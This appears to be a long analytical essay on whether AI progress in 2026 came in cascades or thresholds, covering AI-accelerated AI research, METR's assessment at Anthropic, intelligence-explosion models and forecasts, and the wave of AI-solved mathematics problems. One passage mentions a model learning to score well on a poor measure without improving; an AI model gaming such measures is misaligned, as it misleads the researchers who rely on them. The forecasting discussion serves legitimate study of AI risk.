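OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for over a year, and when the loss reached about 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another, according to 虎嗅网's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay. Smooth gains in the reliability of each step would produce this pattern without any skill having unlocked another, because a single bad step makes a proof fail.

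The chart doesn't rule out a cascade either. Finding a security hole requires reading code, so useful programming at 0.871 plausibly came before expert hacking at 0.828 because hacking depends on programming. But the chart shows only the order, and it compares different models rather than stages of one training run. To test the link, researchers would have to interfere with the earlier skill, as Chen and colleagues did. For instance, they could train a model with very little code in its training data until it reached the same loss on ordinary text, then see whether it could still learn to hack as easily.

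The levels are also less firm than the labels suggest. 虎嗅网 puts transformative ability in cybersecurity below 0.8, but the chart attaches its label to a model at 0.828. Models with the same loss can also perform very differently. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of 0.904, yet OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition and o1 solved 74%. The difference came mostly from reinforcement learning, which taught o1 to reason at length before answering.

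Loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared models that reason at length with those that don't, and found a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep on three of four measures. Those three measures focus mainly on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check answers. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and likewise cautioned that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out what reinforcement learning adds.

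One could read this as a chain of two advances. Pretraining gives a model enough knowledge to occasionally produce a decent line of reasoning, and reinforcement learning can only reward reasoning that the model sometimes produces. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts learns almost nothing from practice, while one that solves it once in twenty can improve quickly. The first advance would then make the second possible once the model's success rate passed some threshold. This mechanism is plausible, but OpenAI's chart can't confirm it because it doesn't separate the contributions of the two stages.

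Ivanov comes closest to separating the effects of pretraining and later training. For 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, a linear formula using only pretraining loss and release date accounts for 90% of the variation in a general index of ability. At a fixed loss, scores still rose 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3-point annual gain of the best freely available models. If an ability appears once pretraining loss falls to a certain level, it should therefore appear at a higher loss as later training improves. The overall index shows no apparent threshold, though an average over many tests would hide one that affected only a few.

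The levels also don't carry over to other companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token without making the model better. A loss of 0.76 is meaningful only for OpenAI's tokens and code.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but adds, in a passage that Davidmanheim reprints, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". The internal model, at 0.732, is 0.032 above the top of that range, a gap that would take about two and a half months to close at the 2026 rate. Mowshowitz records Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which points on the curve so far. The next stretch is a chance to make such predictions. If the threshold explanation is right, models approaching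 0.70 should already get further into problems they can't yet finish, and partial scores should show this. If one skill is about to unlock another, somebody should be able to name both skills beforehand.

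## AI that speeds up the making of better AI

Some of the skills models have gained are useful for building models. A company can use this year's model to write the code that trains next year's, so its research may speed up even if it hires nobody. The research loop is this feedback, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. It is more commonly called recursive self-improvement, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that people use that phrase inconsistently, some for any technology that helps to improve itself and others only for one that does so without human help.

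### One turn of the loop

In this loop, AI helps write code, the code runs experiments to test ideas, and the ideas that work go into a better model.

The best-documented change is in coding. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic counted how much code its engineers merged, or added to the company's shared programs. The amount per engineer was steady from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

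The two bends in that curve look like a short cascade. A model that can run its code can test whether it works, and few engineers would leave a model unsupervised for hours if it couldn't check its work. But Anthropic's figures show only the order of events, and the models were also improving in other ways at the same time.

Experiments need chips as well as code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its R&D computing power in 2024 for the final training of its products, and the rest for experiments. Faster code lets the same chips run more experiments. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up a piece of training code. According to Tom's Hardware, the resulting code ran about 3 times as fast as the original in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Models would presumably achieve smaller speedups on code that a company has already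 tuned for years.

The evidence on ideas is weaker. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models for METR on tasks that call for judgment (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). One task was to design new ways of evaluating AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Si and colleagues in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. Ideas that reviewers rate highly can still fail when somebody tries them.

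The last link is training the better model, which takes about three months, and then the loop starts again. This repetition makes it a cycle, and it is also recursion because the new model does the research better than the old one. It doesn't meet Yudkowsky's stricter standard, because current models only help build their successors and don't rewrite themselves.

Each round of AI helping to build better AI can contain cascades. Faster training code might make a new kind of experiment practical, and that experiment might lead to an unexpected idea. If progress depends on particular discoveries, past returns are a much poorer guide for forecasting.

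### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could also help to improve the chips it runs on. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops that differ in how long one cycle takes. Its rough estimates of these times assume that AI does all the relevant work and that neither regulation nor conflict interferes.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that it speeds up by itself | Room for improvement |
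|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | A trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies | Many months to update factories and make new chips | About 65% | A millionfold |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% | A hundred-thousandfold, with energy from Earth |

The last column refers to effective computing power, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. The loop most likely to speed up also takes the longest to complete a cycle, so a sudden jump would most probably come from software. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three.

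Chip technology is recursive, like software, because better chips run better AI, which does better chip research. Each cycle takes longer than in software because somebody has to try new designs and manufacturing methods in the physical world, as Intel's engineers did.

Chip production is closer to an ordinary cycle. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, even if no robot gets smarter. The cycle becomes recursive only if the robots also improve robot design, in which case doubling the inputs would more than double the output. Scarce raw materials would reduce the output gained from each doubling.

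Forethought expects AI to automate software work first, chip research second and chip production last. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can collect all the data they need by watching their own staff. Chip researchers often pass on their knowledge from master to apprentice, which leaves less for a model to learn from, and chip factories need capable robots. If progress in software makes the later stages possible, the three stages form a cascade in which each stage is its own feedback loop. The later stages need not follow quickly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold, then progress slows and the loops that involve chips take over only gradually.

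In another loop, better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues note that for now the companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations. The loop can therefore move faster than sales alone would allow, or stop if investors lose confidence.

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

A simple model shows what would make the software loop speed up. Let S be the level of software, meaning how much a given set of chips can achieve, and let R be all the research done so far. Suppose that

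S = R^r

and that new research arrives at a rate proportional to S, because better AI does more research. To double S, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But research now arrives twice as fast, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last.

| r | Research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | First five doublings, in months, if the first takes 12 |
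|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2, 24.0 |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6.0, 4.8 |

Ideas become harder to find in all three cases, so each doubling needs more research than the one before. The outcome depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. The critical value is r = 1, which corresponds to a multiplication factor of 1 in a chain of advances.

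At r = 1.5, the times add up to only 58 months no matter how many doublings are included, so S would become infinite in less than five years, which is impossible for real software. In this example the seventh doubling takes three months, about as long as it now takes to train a model. From then on, training time would limit the loop's speed unless training became faster too.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Forethought cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which found between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research input in several areas of AI. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, after allowing for other kinds of progress and counting only the thinking that goes into research. At 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so the doubling time halves only after six doublings, when software is 64 times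 as good. At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and the loop soon dies out.

Cunningham and colleagues get a value of about 1 more simply, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If both triple every year, r is ln 3/ln 3, or 1. But they also list estimates of efficiency growth of 2.5 times a year for pretraining the largest models and 10 times a year for training as a whole. With the same growth in research input, r would be about 0.8 or 2.1. We therefore can't tell from the historical data whether the loop would speed up.

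### Scarce chips and harder ideas

The assumption that research input grows in proportion to S may also be wrong, since extra AI researchers may be of little use to a company whose chips are all already in use.

Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally, so that research input grows only with the square root of labour when the number of chips is fixed. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. At r = 1.5 that is 1.12, so a loop that was speeding up now slows down, and it would need an r above 2 to accelerate. (Applying this to Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 would count the shortage of chips twice, because their figure is already a return on thinking alone.)

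More efficient training also lets researchers run more experiments on each chip. Whether that is enough to sustain the loop depends on how large the useful experiments have to be. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline analysis, labour could easily replace computing power in research, so the loop might well continue. When they accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, they found almost no scope for replacement, which implies the opposite. The data were too poor to decide between the two analyses.

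AI's uneven abilities could also end the loop early. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing power, half for a process that AI can improve and half for one that it can't. Making the first process ten times as efficient reduces the total to 55 units, and even perfecting it would only reduce the total to 50. Some processes are also close to their limit. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, its efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect these limits to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the easy part runs out, a pattern similar to that of Kolodny's toolkits.

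Cunningham and colleagues checked how close the loop is to sustaining itself by looking at how much each improvement in AI adds to research productivity. They measured improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On past evidence, doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if those points also double research productivity, which they calculated requires a gain of at least 15% per point. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point. Doubling training efficiency would then raise research productivity by only about 50%. If nothing else were growing, each further doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last.

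They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the 9% has been rising. The calculation still distinguishes how much AI speeds up research from whether that speed-up sustains itself. If a new model makes research twice as fast but its successors don't speed it up further, progress jumps to a higher pace and then slows again as ideas become harder to find.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

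Most evidence about the loop comes from the companies themselves. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff was at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

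METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

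When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, a 40% rise in pace, which is much less remarkable than a near doubling. METR suggested that the gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

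Even taken at face value, the result isn't a discontinuity. By AI Impacts' formula, a year at 1.9 times the old pace puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead of its trend, far short of the ten-year threshold. The rate of progress changed, as one would expect if the research loop were starting to work. The public models alone could also fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule that out. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

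Outsiders can't check the most important parts of METR's assessment. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI and its analysis of bottlenecks. METR also acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore argue about the 1.9, but they mostly have to trust METR's judgment on the 80%.

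Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones, even though it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which might have given it a reason to exaggerate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anthropic's policy treats a doubled pace due to AI as a warning sign. METR reviewed the document's section on automated R&D and thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already reached that threshold.

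### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

Doubling the pace of AI progress may require AI to make researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works this out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence.

AI improves through both better software and more computing power for training. If computing power supplies a third of the progress and keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, or three times as fast if computing power supplies half. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

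Next, Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally in software research. With no extra chips for experiments, the labour speed-up must then be the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Allowing for several months of this effect, Cotra roughly estimates that the labour speed-up needed today is ten times. Each researcher would do ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than nine extra colleagues, who would need briefing and get in one another's way.

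Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. The agreement is striking, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools made them faster. Current tools are far better, so the 19% is out of date, but the warning about self-reports still applies. METR (2026) thought the staff survey used in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain that spring, but Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast.

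If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. This depends on several assumptions that METR's figures can't establish. One is that labour and experiments matter equally, which may be roughly right for a tenfold speed-up but wrong for a hundredfold one, because researchers would then produce far more ideas than the chips could test. Another is that each new model speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down. A faster pace over the past year is equally consistent with this and with a temporary burst of growth.

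METR's result counts against the most pessimistic view of bottlenecks, which is that research needs labour and chips in fixed proportions. If that were true, speeding up labour alone would have achieved almost nothing. So if METR is right about AI's share, either labour and chips can partly replace each other or AI has found ways to get more out of the chips.

The speed-up also surprised people who had been forecasting it. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, also underestimated it. In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's figures imply a factor of 1.7 due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up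 that large by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues offer some possible explanations but have not settled on one.

All of them now think an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather keep its AIs and dismiss its researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AIs. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

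They used several methods to reach these dates. A straight-line extrapolation of "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives the second half of 2027. Extending the staff's own reports of their speed-up gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. When they kept only the runs of their old model that matched METR's result, the median was February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the METR report was the largest single influence on their forecast and several of the other methods rely on Anthropic's internal figures.

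### What different forecasters expect in 2027

The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his position during the autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thinks this could happen as early as 2027. AI leading most research inside AI companies would be one sign that it is close to matching experts in every field. Anthropic says that Claude led more than 26% of its R&D work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

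Patel mainly argues that companies can check AI research much as mathematicians can check a proof, because they can see whether a new training method lowers the loss without a deep theory of why. A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work, because a model can learn to score well on a poor measure without becoming more capable. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that there are good general measures, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also pointed out that breakthroughs in one area tend to help in others, as when the transformer came from work on translation and proved useful for almost everything.

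Wu's objection is strongest where the results are slow or vague, such as choosing which research direction to fund. Patel's reply is fair for pretraining, where loss has been a useful guide for years. Much of Patel's case is also that many good ideas are still unused. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued to Patel that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If models now find such ideas by combining existing work, progress could be very fast, but it would come from an overhang and slow once the unused ideas ran out.

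Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also expects much more from further progress in training. A Chinese report on his essay about loss had a headline about a possible "avalanche-style" acceleration in 2027. The essay gives a more specific marker, a range for the next transformative abilities. OpenAI's models would enter that range in the first months of 2027 if they kept improving at the 2026 rate.

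Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, accepts that AI will speed up much of AI development but does not expect this to lead to general superintelligence. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Lambert suggests that researchers at the big companies are impressed because engineering, a large part of their job, is getting much easier. Speed and cost are easy to measure, so AI can keep improving them, and Lambert expects it to bring chips close to their maximum efficiency within a few years. Good ideas then become more valuable, because anyone can try them. Lambert thinks AI could automate the pretraining research behind the current kind of model in two to three years, but doubts that this will make models "dramatically different in nature".

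On this view, 2027 should bring cheaper models, quicker experiments and many discoveries that connect neighbouring fields, but not AI that outperforms people at everything. This would be a growth spurt in Cunningham's sense, limited by ideas, which AI doesn't speed up enough. METR's tests of judgment support this view for now. But automating research on architecture and data would cover a good deal of what AI researchers do, so the line between engineering and ideas may be less firm than Lambert suggests.

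Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about the software loop. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it a little over 50%. Erdil doubts that better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips and data, could keep accelerating through many tenfold improvements. Both accept that the gap between their estimates is not enormous, and that either chance is high enough to require a serious plan.

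Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about 2027 much more than those probabilities suggest. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research that year, and expects superintelligence to follow quickly. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and robots that can do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

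Several of these forecasts predict better coding agents and cheaper models in 2027, so those changes would do little to show which forecast is right. A repeat of METR's assessment would be more useful. If the pace at Anthropic rose to three or four times the old rate with no faster growth in computing power, the loop would be getting stronger, which would be evidence against Erdil's and Lambert's views. If the pace stayed near twice the old rate, or fell back as the easy savings ran out, the past year would look like a one-time speedup. Tests of judgment could give an earlier sign, because Kokotajlo's forecast requires AI to become good at choosing research directions within months, while Lambert's does not.

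## The wave of mathematical results in 2026 as a test case

Mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems, some of which are more than a century old. A sudden gain in ability should therefore be easier to see in mathematics than in AI research, where companies keep many of their results secret. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranked problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 were resolved each year. People and AI systems resolved 32 of them in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most resolved in any earlier year was four.

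The old rate was therefore less than one problem a year. If we treat the six months as a single step, the wave was more than 30 years ahead of the trend by AI Impacts' formula, which makes it a moderate discontinuity. None of the 32 results would count on its own, because each added only about a year's worth of progress.

The ranking measures fame, and AI companies looking for publicity aim at famous problems, so progress on the top 100 may have sped up more than progress in mathematics as a whole. The ranking could also undercount solutions from earlier years, because a problem solved in 1995 had less time to collect mentions as an open problem than one that stayed open until 2026. Neither bias seems large enough to explain the rise from four solutions a year to 32 in six months.

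Other counts need similar care. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, a website that tracks problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved". But Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, and the website was only updating its records. In August 2026, *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) called acceleration in mathematics likely but hard to benchmark, even though submissions of new papers had doubled in some areas in under a year.

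There are at least four ways to explain the wave, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Cascade of results | Later proofs use earlier AI proofs, so related problems fall in sequence |
| Threshold effect | One model solves many unrelated problems at about the same time, each from scratch |
| More effort and money | Results follow spending, and older models would have succeeded with the same budget |
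| Selective reporting | Companies hide a mass of failures, and models do much worse when outsiders choose the problems |

### One model and 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The groups cover 17 areas, from number theory to mathematical physics (机器之心, *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题*, 2026). OpenAI says most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

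This is close to what a threshold effect predicts. An agent that works alone for a few hours on one problem has little chance to build on 371 other results. The problems also have little in common. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists a sample of results that interested Aaronson, including a faster Fourier transform (a basic tool of signal processing) and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems.

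The Unique Games proof is a useful case because mathematicians already knew what would follow from it. They had shown that many other results would be true if the conjecture was, so a proof could have set off a cascade. But the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told Aaronson that the release also contained direct proofs of its main applications, which means the model did not need the conjecture to reach them.

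A threshold could produce such a wave because errors compound over long tasks. If a proof takes 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about one proof in 170. At 97.7% it finishes about one in ten, which is roughly the share of the 4,000 problems on which OpenAI's model made some progress. Real problems differ in length, so the rise would be more spread out, but it could still be quick.

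OpenAI could test whether the wave was a cascade or a threshold effect by rerunning the same model on the 3,600 or so problems it failed to solve, once with access to the 372 results and once without. If the wave was a cascade, the model should solve many more problems when it has the results. If it was a threshold effect, the two runs should come out about the same, and most of the remaining problems would stay unsolved until there was a better model.

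### Results that did build on one another

One of the manuscripts answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem by proving that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that the proof depends on two other new results from the same release. If either is wrong, the proof fails, so these dependencies are enabling links in the strict sense.

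Another manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, where a quantity called the real part is 1/2. Nobody had been able to exclude zeros from any strip of fixed width beside that line. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Four other papers in the release cite this result, and Leech and colleagues found a follow-up from outside the release.

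Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the full hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal proof is a library of 17 million lines that depends directly only on Mathlib, a shared collection of computer-checked mathematics. This suggests that they did not simply push 7/8 down to 1/2, though the library could still contain its own version of somebody else's argument. The proof does have a looser connection to OpenAI's work. Alpöge recognised one of OpenAI's recent arguments as an incomplete form of an old method for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and was working with that method from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release. The final proof developed from it.

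At least one AI result probably helped someone choose a route to a much bigger one. This is the best candidate for a cascade in the wave, and the link between the two results was a person who had planned to work on the problem since their student days. Nobody knows whether the proof would have come without OpenAI's argument, or would only have come a few months later.

Two of the solutions shared a method, but neither needed the other. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it in another. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". A human insight made both problems easier.

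This suggests that part of the wave came from an overhang. Over decades, mathematicians had accumulated methods in one field that could solve problems in another, but hardly anyone knew both fields well enough to notice. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), says people are now mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". If he is right, the pace should drop once the problems that existing methods can solve run out, unless AI also becomes good at posing new ones.

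Mathlib is a better example of accumulation. People built it up over years, and anyone writing a formal proof can start from what it contains. Some newer projects try to speed this up. Colin Snyder's system Star Fleet stores every verified lemma in a graph so that later proofs can use it. It lists proposed solutions to 27 Erdős problems. ProofAtlas, a shared site where AI agents can continue one another's work, lists nine outcomes. These totals are much smaller than OpenAI's 372, but the projects don't have OpenAI's unreleased model, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well accumulation could work with a stronger model.

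### Money and missing failures

More effort is certainly going into open problems. The website Left to Solve offers 57,410 of them to anyone who wants to point an AI agent at one. Tao also complains that even a rumour of somebody working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first.

But Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of the October results cost only $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, the entire run of 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that an earlier version of the model had produced ten notable results in August for about $2,000 of computing in total. Many universities could have afforded that, but none had the model. OpenAI had also been trying its models on open problems for over a year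 before they began to solve many of them, which suggests that effort was not the main cause.

Money did matter for the hardest problems, where a company with a good model and a large budget can evidently go further than one with only the model. OpenAI says that the 7/8 result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours. Patel reports that another system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward.

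Selective reporting can affect how good the models look, though it can't produce a valid proof. With its October release, OpenAI disclosed that about 9% of the problems it tried led to a result. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI claims a full solution for only 63% of those, so the rate for complete solutions is nearer 6%. OpenAI gave no such figure for the ten results in August, and a writer at the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1–5% of the conjectures it tried. Readers who saw only the ten successes could easily have overestimated the model's chance of solving the next problem they gave it.

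People outside the AI companies have also chosen the problems. Mathematicians set the First Proof test, and 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers from its second round. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten problems received a passing grade across four AI systems. Ten problems are too few for a reliable success rate, but AI companies could not drop the ones their models failed. They also could not choose what went into djbinder's top 100.

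The counts don't support the related suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be easy to check and may require more searching than thought, though Patel grants that progress has leaned toward them. Counterexamples make up 21% of the October results. In djbinder's longer list of 300 problems, they account for a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

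### The chain behind the model

Even if a threshold explains most of the wave, a cascade may explain how the models reached it. According to Patel, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely solve any problems from a school competition in 2024, and won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Early in 2026 they were solving Erdős problems, though perhaps ones nobody had tried very hard to solve.

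Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls the Olympiad, where several models solved five of the six problems, the tipping point. Mathematicians who had dismissed AI as too error-prone began to experiment with it. A year later, the results came within days of one another. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that a 30-year-old conjecture about networks was refuted on 23 July 2026 and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture on 30 July. OpenAI announced its ten results on 1 August.

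A chain of advances could reasonably explain the 2026 results, starting with the step from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Better reasoning then made it worthwhile to let models work for hours, and proof checkers such as Lean made it practical to trust their output. Each of these steps, though not itself a theorem, would have helped with thousands of problems at once.

On this account, fairly steady improvements in models, each enabling the next, took them past a threshold, after which the theorems arrived together. This seems the best reading of the evidence, but the evidence that one improvement enabled another is mostly that they came in that order. A stronger test would be to give the same 4,000 problems to several older models, with three hours each. If the success rate rose smoothly from almost nothing between the older and newer models, the threshold explanation would gain support.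 Testing whether a particular step enabled the next would also require a model that had gone through all the training except that step.

### Does mathematics preview AI research?

Patel thinks that what happened in mathematics will soon happen in AI research. He argues that working through thousands of small questions would be worth much more in AI research, because mathematicians care about a conjecture mainly for the ideas its proof might bring, and so find a proof nobody understands somewhat disappointing. (Hardly anyone understood any of the proofs when Aaronson wrote, the day after the October release.) An AI company is happy with a training trick nobody understands, as long as it makes the model better.

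That part of the argument is sound, but it leaves out how much harder it is to find out which answers are right. Alpöge released the Riemann proof on 20 November. By the next day, Rubinstein had compiled all 175,187 files and run a second, independently written checker over the nearly 1.5 million declarations the theorems depend on, without finding an error (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Understanding the proof takes longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses on 22 November, but people could know the theorem was true without it.

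No tool can verify a training method the way Lean verifies a proof. Researchers can test a method on a small model in hours or days, but the gain may vanish in a large model, which takes months to train. Small tests also produce false positives. Suppose an AI proposes 4,000 training tricks, of which 372 work, and a quick test passes all of those and one in twenty of the rest. About 180 useless tricks will pass, making up about a third of the apparent successes, and researchers will have to run larger experiments to weed them out.

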